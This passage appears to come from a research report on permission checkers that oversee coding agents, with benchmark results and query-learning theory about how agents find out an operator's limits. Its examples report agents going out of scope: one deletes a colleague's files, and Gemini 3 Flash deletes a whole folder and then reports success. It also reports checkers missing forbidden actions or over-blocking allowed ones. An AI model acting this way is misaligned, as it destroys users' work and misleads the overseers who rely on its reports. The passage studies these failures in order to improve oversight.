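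Later results are somewhat better. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the company planted in a coding study. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also attacked the checker with synthetic cases. Anthropic then gave the checker more information about its surroundings and explicit rules for handling data, and the checker's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, it's unclear from this result which of them helped.

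Other companies publish less than Anthropic about their permission checkers. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the checker in Cursor, another programming agent. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Unlike Anthropic's checker, it can open files, because the command `python script.py` doesn't show what the script does. The developers also run each test case several times. If the checker allows an action six times and blocks it four times, they usually conclude that the policy is underspecified. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so the 4% could reflect good judgement or leniency.

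OpenAI's programming agent Codex has a similar checker. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the checker approved 99.1% of the real actions that needed review and stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions.

### Three products on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's goal is clear but the limits are not. On the 128 software operations tasks in its benchmark, AmPermBench, auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope. One reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions never reached the checker, because the agent made the change by editing a project file and such edits are exempt. The exemption depends on an action's form, not its effect, which is also a weakness of denylists. Even among the 160 actions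 that did reach the checker, it missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the allowed ones.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The tasks involve cancelling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting old files and deleting branches (separate lines of work on a program). Each task has an answer key that lists the objects the agent may change. An action is out of scope if it affects anything else.

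In one task, a user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approved the deletion.

| Product | Checker model | Miss rate | False-block rate | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 91% |
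| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 103% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 111% |

The last column adds the percentage of forbidden actions a checker missed to the percentage of allowed actions it wrongly blocked. A perfect checker scores zero. A checker that blocked at random with probability q would miss 1 − q of the forbidden actions and wrongly block q of the allowed ones, so it would score 100% for any q. Auto mode scores about 17% on Anthropic's own data, but all three products score close to 100% on these tasks. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how often each checker blocked forbidden actions and how often it blocked allowed ones.

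The three agents were also guessing what was in scope. They went out of scope in 0%, 0% and 3% of requests that named their target, but in 31%, 75% and 31% of requests that gave only a range of tickets and left out the word "my".

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same on a larger scale in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the request stated the action, the target and the possible damage. When the agents acted, they hit the wrong target or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. A checker that reviews such an action judges the agent's guess using the same incomplete request.

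### Stronger models and more context

To find out what the checkers lacked, Yang and colleagues resubmitted the recorded actions for judgement without carrying them out, changing one thing at a time.

When each checker's model was replaced with a stronger one from the same company, Codex's misses rose from 77 of 84 to 82, and Qwen Code's from 25 of 35 to 26. Claude Code's fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but this doesn't show that the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged actions better. It refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, so everything the first stage flagged stayed blocked, whether or not it was harmful. On 224 allowed actions from another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

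Results also varied when the same test was repeated. Claude Code's default checker judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so small differences between models mean little here.

The researchers then tested nine models, one of them in two versions, for a total of ten settings. Each setting used the same procedure on all 143 out-of-scope actions and 84 allowed ones. The settings missed between 29% and 87% of the out-of-scope actions. The one that best separated the two kinds of action still missed 29% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 30% of the allowed ones.

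More context didn't reduce misses either. The average miss rate was 58% at first, 62% when the models also received the tools' outputs, and 59% when they received each object's current owner and status as well. But false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. With all the extra information, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate dropped from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

The extra facts couldn't help much without a rule to apply them to. For example, a colleague's ownership of a file counts against deleting it only if the user wanted the agent to leave other people's files alone. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule they broke appeared in neither the request nor any tool output.

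### Adding the missing rule

Yang and colleagues next added one scope statement to each request. For the file-deletion task, for example, the statement permits deleting only files that are in the development area, belong to a user called alex and are part of a component called auth. Because the statement gives conditions instead of listing files, the checker still has to work out whether each file meets them. The researchers ran the three products on the same recorded actions again.

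| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, with scope statement | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, with scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Codex has a range because the researchers ran that comparison twice. Its drop in false blocks just missed statistical significance, but all the other changes were clearly significant. The sum of the two error rates fell from 102–109% to 10–29%. Adding a single sentence reduced both errors, whereas making a checker more cautious or more lenient usually reduces one and increases the other.

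In the common procedure, the scope statements cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding the tools' outputs now helped too, cutting it to 2%. The clearest case was cancelling a job by its number. The number doesn't show who owns the job, so the models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations even when given the rule. When they also saw the outputs, they missed 4%. This shows a drawback of Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from its checker. Withholding them protects the checker from planted instructions, but it also hides facts that some rules depend on.

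Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. It still approved some forbidden actions that it had correctly rated as poorly authorised. In the second run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or small. In effect, it applied the ban less strictly when the damage would be slight, which an operator who has forbidden something outright may not want.

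The scope statements had an even larger effect on the agents. When the three products reran all the tasks with the statements in the requests, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code did less well largely because it kept trying to write to a memory file, which its checker didn't allow. This may be the most useful result for an operator, because it doesn't depend on the checker catching out-of-scope actions.

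### Limits that no checker could infer

The researchers took the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so every statement is complete and correct. The statements told the checkers how the test defined a wrong answer, so it is unsurprising that they improved the results. The experiment shows how well checkers apply a rule they are given, but not how well they would do with the rules that people actually write, which may be incomplete or out of date.

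The high miss rates under the original requests should be interpreted with the same care. Suppose two users send the same request to clean up old files. One wants the agent to leave colleagues' files alone, and the other runs the project and wants those deleted too. If the checker receives the same input in both cases, it must block the deletion of colleagues' files equally often in both, so its two error rates again add up to 100%. A more capable model can't lower that total, because the input doesn't distinguish the two users. It can only reduce one error rate by raising the other.

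Under Anthropic's instructions, whatever the agent decides on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This cautious default is a form of residual prohibition. It lets through fewer actions the user meant to forbid but blocks more that the user would have allowed, and it doesn't distinguish between the two users.

However, the checkers did better than chance. The best setting in the common procedure had error rates of 29% and 30%. Most people would hesitate before deleting a colleague's work, and a model that has learned this can guess some of a typical user's limits. Some of the 132 unstated rules were presumably easier to guess than others. For instance, a rule restricting a cleanup to one software component seems much harder to guess than a rule to leave other people's files alone.

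A limit may also be missing from the request but written down elsewhere. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, built pairs of simulated companies for such cases. In nearly every pair, the agent gets the same request and starting information, but a record in the company's systems makes the request permissible in one company and forbidden in the other. The agent succeeds on a pair only if it does the work in the first company and causes no harm in the second. On 100 difficult tasks, the best of 11 model configurations succeeded on 59.8% of pairs.

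The agents usually broke rules while gathering information. In the forbidding companies, 78.3% of violations involved opening protected records too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had enough evidence. In a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records, Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to carry out, but not what the checks would show. The models' success rates, which had ranged from 30.6% to 86.1%, rose to between 97.2% and 100%, so the models could apply the rule but often didn't anticipate that there was one.

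The office agent could have this problem with D. If the company's data policy is in a shared folder, the agent can find out that it isn't allowed to touch customer records. But it has to read the policy before it opens a customer file to see what the task involves.

In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested whether adding examples and counterexamples helps models apply a rule that the operator has stated too briefly. Twenty-three models applied one-sentence definitions, such as one for permanently deleting data, to synthetic tool calls, with and without these lists. With the lists, the share of hazards detected rose for all 23 models, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and false positives fell for 21 of them. For one model, Jev 1.14, detection rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

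Three strong models did about as well when the same boundaries were written as paragraphs of prose, so they needed the information rather than the format. Beno, whose company makes a policy engine of this kind, notes the same circularity as in the scope statements. The labels were based on the fuller boundaries, so a model that missed a hazard when given only the definition may have read the rule more narrowly but reasonably.

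The office operator could similarly write C in one sentence, with the three exports as examples, and a brochure mailing and an internal analysis as counterexamples.

### Why 17% and 54% can both be right

Anthropic's checker missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's own test, 54% in the test by Yang and colleagues, and 70.3% in the earlier test by Ji, Li and colleagues. The miss rate of OpenAI's checker varied even more, from 9.7% of synthetic cases to 93% of real proposals on AmPermBench. The product versions differ and some of the samples are small, but most of the variation probably comes from the kind of action in each test.

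Somebody noticed and objected to each of Anthropic's 52 actions. Many of them, such as using a password that the agent happened to find, would alarm any programmer. In AmPermBench, the forbidden action may be a routine restart of an ordinary service, forbidden only because the user didn't have that part of the system in mind. Ji and colleagues, who designed the benchmark to be ambiguous, say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

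Anthropic's way of collecting cases could also make 17% an underestimate of the miss rate in everyday use. If an agent deleted the wrong file and neither the employee nor a later review caught it, the action isn't among the 52. A checker is also most likely to miss such actions, because they look normal.

The rate of false blocks varies for a similar reason. The checker blocked 0.4% of the 10,000 real calls, nearly all of which were presumably routine. In AmPermBench, where the allowed actions closely resemble the forbidden ones, it blocked 37% of the allowed actions. Yang and colleagues also ran banking and messaging tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions, and Claude Code blocked about 12% of the allowed actions in those tasks.

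So an operator can't use either miss rate as a forecast. If half of an agent's forbidden actions are visibly dangerous and half break an unstated limit, miss rates of 17% and 54% average about 36%. The office agent's exports of customer data are closer to the visibly dangerous kind, and auto mode missed only 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic leaks. If the operator means F or O, a brochure mailing would break an unstated limit, though nothing about it looks wrong.

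### Applying rules that are fully stated

Once the operator has written the rule down, the checker no longer has to infer it but still has to apply it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this skill separately. They gave models a conversation between a user and a chatbot, together with a complete written policy, and asked for the exact set of rules that the conversation broke. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The results for GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models they tested in June 2026, were:

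| Policy | Rules, on average | Exactly right | Accuracy per rule, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 96% |
| The same, plus exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 96% |
| Similar rules in an invented vocabulary | 33 | 12.9% | 94% |

The third column makes the models look worse than they are, because one misjudged rule makes the whole answer count as wrong. The last column roughly converts these scores to accuracy per rule. If a model judges each of k rules correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole set right with probability aᵏ. By this measure, the longer policy accounts for the whole drop between the first two rows. Some of the remaining errors may be in the benchmark's labels, since other language models produced them and human experts agreed with just over 90% of those they reviewed.

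A permission checker can block an action without naming every rule it breaks, which makes its job easier in one respect. But small errors on individual rules still add up. Given only the rules' definitions, Jev 1.14 gave a false alarm on 2.49% of the rule judgements that should have been negative. Because it checked every action against 23 rules, these errors led it to interrupt 30.6% of harmless actions.

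Specialised checking models had much more trouble with long policies. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B found the exact set in 38.6% of cases with separate rules, but only 2.0% once there were exceptions and conditions. Asking it about one rule at a time, with the relevant context, raised the second figure to 42.3%. An operator with a cheap checker may therefore do better to have it judge each rule separately, although this takes more calls.

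The models made two typical mistakes. When the rules were separate, they often reacted to a keyword without checking what the speaker meant, so a chatbot that reported or denied a forbidden claim could be marked as having made it. When the policy had exceptions, most models erred mainly on those. They found a phrase that resembled the exception's condition and overlooked other details showing that the exception didn't apply.

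Auto mode's misses take much the same form, because a user's approval works as an exception to a soft block. The checker found words that looked like approval but didn't confirm that they covered the action. An office operator might write that no customer data may leave the company except payment records sent to the company's bank. Although this rule is complete, a checker that makes the same mistake could approve sending payment records to a supplier.

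## When to ask and what to ask

The checkers described so far mostly approve or block an action, but they can also ask the operator. A correct answer prevents both wrong approvals and wrong blocks, but asking takes the operator's time and delays the work. So the agent has to decide when a question is worth the time and delay, and which question to ask.

### Block, allow or ask

Let p be the probability that the operator forbids an action, c_under the cost of letting a forbidden action through, and c_over the cost of blocking an allowed one. Then

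expected cost of allowing = p × c_under

expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × c_over

Blocking is the cheaper guess when p × c_under is greater than (1 − p) × c_over, which rearranges to

p > c_over ÷ (c_over + c_under)

A correct answer avoids the loss from either guess and leaves only the loss from asking. The agent should therefore ask when that loss is smaller than the loss from the better guess.

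Suppose a miss costs 20 times as much as a false block, so the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The earlier posterior, which assumed that the operator had picked the three exports at random from the forbidden actions, then gives these results, with costs measured in false blocks:

| Action | Chance it is forbidden | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Better guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data by a new route | 89% | 17.8 | 0.11 | block |
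| Internal analysis of customer data | 9.3% | 1.86 | 0.91 | block |
| Mailing a brochure | 5.35% | 1.07 | 0.95 | block |
| Confirming a meeting with a client | 0.6% | 0.12 | 0.99 | allow |

The agent should block the brochure even though the operator very probably allows it. Asking about the brochure is worth up to 0.95 false blocks. If a miss is only as bad as 10 false blocks, the threshold for blocking rises to 9.1% and allowing the brochure becomes the better guess. The expected loss is then 0.54 false blocks, which is also the most a question is worth. In practice, c_under should vary with the action, since an unwanted brochure does less harm than a leaked customer database.

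A question that affects only one action is never worth more than one false block, because the agent can always block instead. It is worth most when p is at the threshold, which may be far from 50%. If the operator had been watching only customer-data alerts, the chance that the brochure is forbidden would be 48%. Blocking would then be clearly right, and a question would be worth only 0.52 of a false block, even though the agent would be much less certain of the answer.

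Most answers apply to more than one action. In the week with 120 brochure mailings, blocking all of them would produce about 114 false blocks on average, so a single question that settles whether to block them could prevent up to that many. Asking can also become more harmful if people who receive many questions start approving actions without reading.

Some agents don't ask even when a mistake would do serious harm. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an instruction that began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking, deleted the archive it had just made, and reported success. In another case, a $5 million transfer failed only because the account didn't have enough money. If a wrong deletion is 1,000 times as bad as having to ask a question, asking is better than going ahead whenever the chance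 of a mistake exceeds one in 1,000.

### Questions about actions

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) sorts the questions a learner might ask into types. In a membership query, the agent asks whether the operator forbids one action. In an equivalence query, the agent proposes a whole rule, and the operator either confirms it or gives a counterexample, an action that the rule misclassifies.

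A series of n yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2ⁿ ways, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ rules. To identify one of k rules with certainty, the agent may therefore need at least log₂ k answers. For the five office rules log₂ 5 is 2.3, so two questions can't always be enough. Three can:

1. Ask about the brochure. If the operator forbids it, the rule is F or O, and a question about confirming a meeting settles which.
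2. If the brochure is allowed, ask about internal analysis of customer data. If the operator forbids that, the rule is D.
3. If internal analysis is allowed too, ask about exporting customer data by a new route. The rule is C if the operator forbids it and L otherwise.

Other classes need far more questions than log₂ k. Suppose the operator forbids the three exports and exactly one of the other 97 kinds of action, and the agent doesn't know which. There are 97 candidate rules, so the logarithm gives a minimum of seven questions. But each time the operator says an action is allowed, the agent eliminates only one rule, so in the worst case it needs 96 questions. Angluin proved that an agent using only membership queries may need N − 1 of them for any N rules where every pair has exactly the same actions in common.

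The agent can avoid the long search by asking whether the operator forbids anything besides the three exports and, if so, requesting an example. One answer is then enough. Angluin calls this a superset query. She also points out that learners may struggle to construct realistic single cases, such as an artificial X-ray with just the right features, and that more general questions may then work better.

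### Questions about rules

An agent can learn the rule with few equivalence queries if it may propose any set of actions. Angluin describes a majority-vote strategy in which the agent proposes a set containing every action that more than half of the remaining rules forbid. Each counterexample eliminates at least half of those rules, so about log₂ k proposals are enough for k candidate rules.

For the office, the agent needs at most two proposals. It first proposes C, because four of the five rules forbid C's ten kinds of action and at most two rules forbid any other kind. If the operator objects that brochures are forbidden too, only F and O remain. The agent then proposes F, and a second objection leaves O.

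The difficulty is that the operator has to judge a general statement. Someone who reads "no customer data may leave the company" may agree without thinking of the payment records that go to the bank. Angluin doubts that experts can reliably answer equivalence queries, and suggests checking the proposed rule against randomly drawn actions that the expert has labelled. For the i-th proposal, the number of actions to check is

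(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

A rule that misclassifies more than a fraction ε of actions passes q checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. The formula keeps the total chance of accepting such a rule below δ, however many proposals the learner makes. With ε = δ = 0.1, the learner must check 30 actions for the first proposal and 37 for the second.

This standard allows errors on rare actions. In the week when the agent proposed 10 exports among 210 actions, 30 random draws would include no exports about 23% of the time, and L and C would then do equally well. An operator who cares mainly about exports should label a separate sample of them.

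### Examples from a helpful operator

The operator can also volunteer examples, and may need fewer because the operator already knows the rule. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines a teaching sequence as a set of labelled examples that only one rule in a class of possible rules fits. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest such sequence for the rule that needs the most examples. The definition makes no assumption about how the learner chooses among rules that fit, so the operator and the agent can't rely on a private code.

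Given the three blocked exports, the office rules need these further examples:

| Rule | Examples that leave only this rule | Number |
|---|---|---|
| L | a new export route, allowed | 1 |
| D | internal analysis, forbidden | 1 |
| O | a meeting confirmation, forbidden | 1 |
| F | a brochure, forbidden; a meeting confirmation, allowed | 2 |
| C | a new export route, forbidden; a brochure and internal analysis, allowed | 3 |

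C, the most probable rule, is also the hardest to teach. It needs the three examples described earlier, so the teaching dimension is three. Goldman and Kearns proved that an agent that asks about individual actions needs at least as many questions as the teaching dimension in the worst case. For these five rules, three questions are enough.

The number of examples needed to teach a rule can also be very different from the number of questions needed to learn it. If the operator forbids one unknown action besides the three exports, blocking that action teaches the rule at once, while an agent asking on its own might need 96 questions. Now add L, the rule that forbids only the three exports, to the class. An operator who means L has to mark all 97 remaining kinds of action as allowed, because any of them could otherwise be the fourth forbidden one. This one extra rule raises the teaching dimension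 from 1 to 97. Goldman and Kearns show that whenever the teaching dimension is one less than the number of rules, removing a single rule brings it down to 1.

When a rule has a boundary, the choice of examples matters a great deal, as the earlier case of forbidden emailing hours shows. A helpful operator needs four examples to specify the hours: the first and last forbidden minutes, and the allowed minute on either side. An agent that already has the three blocked emails can find both ends in up to 19 questions by halving the remaining range with each one. With random blocked emails, 38 examples didn't give the exact hours. For a rule with limits on five quantities, Goldman and Kearns's result gives 12 chosen examples, compared with 461 random ones from the earlier formula.

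In *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm* (Kumar, Chen and Singla, 2021), the learner proposes rules and the teacher picks the most helpful counterexample to each. This may suit an operator who can't predict which cases will confuse the agent.

### The most informative question and the most useful one

With probabilities for the rules, the agent can calculate how much it expects to learn from each question. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Each office rule fixes the answer to a question about an action, so the expected information gain is simply the uncertainty about that answer:

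gain = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table compares the gains under strong sampling, where the blocked examples come from the forbidden set, and weak sampling, where actions came up independently of the rule and the operator labelled them. The last column shows how much a question would reduce the expected loss from later decisions under strong sampling, if a miss is as bad as 20 false blocks and each of the 100 kinds of action comes up once.

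| Ask about | Gain, strong sampling | Gain, weak sampling | Saving, in false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data by a new route | 0.50 bits | 0.01 bits | 3.5 |
| Internal analysis | 0.45 bits | 0.81 bits | 10.5 |
| A brochure | 0.30 bits | 1.00 bits | 16.5 |
| A meeting confirmation | 0.05 bits | 0.81 bits | 3.0 |

Under strong sampling, the agent already thinks the brochure is probably allowed, so it expects to learn most by asking about a new export route. Under weak sampling, it is almost sure that the new route is forbidden but has no idea whether the brochure is allowed, so it expects to learn most by asking about the brochure.

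Even under the same sampling assumption, the new-route question has the larger information gain, but the brochure question has the larger saving and is the better one to ask. Without a question, the agent expects errors equivalent to 27.0 false blocks. More than half of that comes from blocking 15 kinds of company file that contain no customer data, and asking about the brochure resolves all 15. The new-route question mainly separates L from C. That distinction affects only seven kinds of action, and the expected errors from blocking all seven are equivalent to 0.8 false blocks in total.

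Proposing C as the rule does better than any of these questions. A yes or no answer alone gives 0.82 bits. If the operator also names a counterexample, and chooses a brochure when the rule is F or O, the proposal resolves 1.21 of the 1.24 bits of uncertainty and saves 25.8 of the 27.0. This assumes that the operator checks the proposal against everything it covers, which Angluin doubted.

### Learners that never guess

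Some operators would rather answer questions than accept any mistakes. A learner in the "knows what it knows" framework must either predict accurately or say "I don't know" and receive the answer. If the set of candidate rules is finite, the learner can follow the remaining rules where they all agree and ask where they disagree. For the office, this means blocking the three listed exports, allowing the 40 kinds of action that no candidate rule covers, and asking about the other 57 as they come up.

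Each question eliminates at least one rule, so k rules lead to at most k − 1 questions. The office agent asks at most four, one more than if it could choose the order, because it can only ask about actions as they come up in its work. If the agent may make mistakes and the operator corrects each one, it can follow the majority of the remaining rules without asking anything and make at most two mistakes. Other learners fall between these extremes, accepting some mistakes in order to ask fewer questions.

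The guarantee fails if the operator's rule is missing from the class, and the number of questions grows with the size of the class. If the agent considers all 2⁹⁷ possible rules, it has to ask about every unlisted kind of action.

### Guarantees against irreversible mistakes

A small number of mistakes can still be too many if one of them is a leak. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that makes T decisions in a row and can ask a mentor what to do at each. Each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T safely. The agent's regret is

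regret = mentor's chance of getting through safely − agent's chance of getting through safely

The goal is for both the regret and the share of decisions on which the agent asks to approach zero as T grows.

Their first result is that no agent can achieve both in general. The proof places situations on a line and divides the line into sections, each with one right action out of two. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help with the next. If there are many more sections than questions but many fewer sections than decisions, the agent has to guess in most sections and keeps returning to them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk of catastrophe, but the risks accumulate. For example, with a million decisions, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions, and an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per wrong guess, the agent is wrong about 450,000 times and has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding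 catastrophe. A mentor who knew the right action in every section would be perfectly safe.

The second result adds two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, for example one with finite VC dimension when no situation is too concentrated in probability. The other is local generalisation, which means that using the mentor's answer from a similar situation is nearly as safe as using the right answer. If x is the current situation, x′ an earlier one, and μ(x, a) the chance that action a is safe in x, they require

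|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a constant here, unrelated to the office rule.

Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and reduces the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm now proposes. Adjusting the weights keeps mistakes rare, while the distance check keeps each mistake small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation.

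These rates are encouraging for n = 1 but poor for larger n. For a million decisions in one dimension, the formulas give a regret of 0.01 and questions on 10% of decisions. In ten dimensions, they give a regret of 0.52 and questions on 72%. The omitted constants could change these figures a lot, but a guarantee that requires asking about most actions is not much use to an operator.

Local generalisation also depends on how the agent describes its actions. If it judges how similar two actions are by their wording, it will treat an approval to email the customer list to a colleague as good evidence that it may email the list to a stranger.

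The first paper considers only safety, which an agent could often achieve by doing nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) also require the agent to do its job well, in an environment where some actions have permanent effects. For example, one untried action might lead to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help. Some earlier theories avoid this problem by judging the agent only against what is still possible after its mistakes, so an agent that has taken the bad action counts as successful from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor starting from the same place, and prove that both the average loss per step and the rate of asking approach zero under assumptions like those above.

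Another design lets the mentor take over. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) is guaranteed to yield to a mentor the first time an event with a simple enough description occurs, if that description covers a catastrophe. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it over-blocks, making some harmless actions unavailable. The agent is also uncomputable, so no real program can implement it exactly.

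### Questions about side effects

An agent may not need to know the whole rule if it only has to finish one task. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an agent under residual prohibition, which changes only the features its user has explicitly permitted it to change. The agent plans within those limits and asks about other features if changing them would allow a better plan.

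The agent chooses questions by minimax regret, picking the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret here is the difference in value between the best plan the user would have allowed and the best plan the agent knows to be safe after hearing the answer.

Suppose a client wants product information. Sending a brochure is worth 10, sending a plain message is worth 7, and sending a note asking a colleague to phone is worth 2. The agent has permission to send only the note, and it may ask one question.

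| Ask about | Regret if the answer is "allowed" | Regret if the answer is "forbidden" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brochure | 0 | up to 5 (a message might have been fine) | 5 |
| The plain message | up to 3 (the brochure might have been fine) | up to 8 (the brochure might have been fine) | 8 |

If the two permissions were unrelated, the agent should ask about the brochure. Under the five office rules, however, it should ask about the message. Only O forbids the message, and O also forbids the brochure, so the regret of 8 is impossible and the worst-case regret of asking about the message falls to 3.

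That choice looks overcautious if the earlier probabilities are right. The brochure is about 95% likely to be allowed, so asking about it leaves an average regret of 0.24, compared with 2.8 after asking about the message. Minimax regret is most useful when the agent has no probabilities it can trust, which may well be the case with a new operator.

Finding the best set of questions can take a lot of computation. In *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh report that their method is faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best known shortcut. For cases where the agent has no plan it knows to be safe, their *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* presents a method for finding a safe plan, or proving that none exists, while asking about as few side effects as possible.

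### Letting a language model ask

Most of these methods start with a list of candidate rules or features. A language model can work without a list by asking an open question, such as why the operator blocked the three exports. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) calls this approach generative active task elicitation. The model interviews the user in ordinary language and uses the answers to guide its later decisions.

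The researchers tested it on recommending content, making moral judgements and deciding which email addresses are valid. The interviews often led to more accurate predictions than prompts users wrote or examples an algorithm chose for them to label. Users found the interviews no more demanding than these methods, and the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. An office operator might likewise not think of encrypted backups until the agent asks about them.

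*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) found that when models were prompted to identify a product with yes-or-no questions, they asked relevant ones but missed the more informative ones. Many newer models had a similar weakness in the number and category games described earlier.

The two approaches can be combined by having a language model list plausible rules and the actions on which they disagree, then calculating which question has the largest expected saving. This uses the model for what it does well, but the result still depends on the probabilities it assigns to the rules.

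### Testing a reason before adopting it

Operators who refuse an action often add a reason, such as "that had customer names in it". An agent can identify a rule much faster from a reason than from a bare refusal, but if it misunderstands the reason, it may enforce the wrong rule from then on. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, propose TRACE, a method that treats each stated reason as a suggestion to test.

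TRACE keeps a set of requirements that it has already adopted. To consider another, it does the following:

1. It picks a candidate requirement, starting with any that the user's feedback has named.
2. It generates an action that satisfies this candidate and all the adopted requirements, and shows it to the user.
3. If the reply contradicts a requirement in that set, TRACE drops the candidate. Otherwise it tries another such action.
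4. If the candidate survives a fixed number of these tests, TRACE adopts it.

For example, suppose the system is testing the requirement "films from the 1980s". The reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts that requirement and suggests a new one. The reply "I wanted a comedy" also suggests a new requirement but doesn't contradict the one being tested, so the test continues.

If each test has a 20% chance of exposing a wrong requirement, the requirement passes five tests 33% of the time and 15 tests 3.5% of the time. More tests make the result more reliable but take more of the user's attention.

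The paper gives two bounds on the number of candidates TRACE has to test. Let H be the number of possible requirements, K the number the user really has, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. When feedback only reveals contradictions, the bound is

H × ln(2K/δ)

When feedback also names a missing requirement with probability at least p_ext each time it exposes a wrong candidate, the bound is

(64/p_ext) × (K + ln(4/δ))

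The second bound doesn't depend on H, so named reasons should help most when there are many possibilities. But its constant is large. With K = 3, δ = 0.1 and p_ext = 1, the second bound is 429 candidates, and the first bound is lower until H exceeds about 100.

In practice, reasons helped much sooner than that. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 60 possible requirements, TRACE succeeded in 99% of games with named reasons, testing 18 candidates on average. Without them, it succeeded in 74% and tested 51. Even with only nine possible requirements, reasons cut the number of candidates from nine to four.

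The main practical test was a film recommendation task with simulated users. TRACE's final list satisfied the user in 73% of cases when each method could show at most 20 recommendation lists, and in 86% when the limit was 60. The best prompting methods, which used a small language model and received the same feedback, reached 42% and 48%.

The researchers also replaced some of the named requirements with false ones. The table compares TRACE, with a larger budget, against the best method that adopted each named requirement immediately.

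| Named requirements replaced | TRACE | Immediate adoption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Testing before adopting clearly helps in this task. But the program that detected contradictions read feedback written from fixed templates, and the researchers left it intact when they corrupted the names. When they replaced the program with a small language model, success in the version without named reasons fell from 51% to 12%. Real operators don't write from templates, so a deployed version would need a much better detector.

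A more basic difficulty for an operator setting limits is that TRACE looks for one acceptable action and doesn't try to find everything the operator would accept. It guarantees that, with high probability, every action it still considers satisfies all the user's requirements. This guarantee covers under-blocking but doesn't limit over-blocking.

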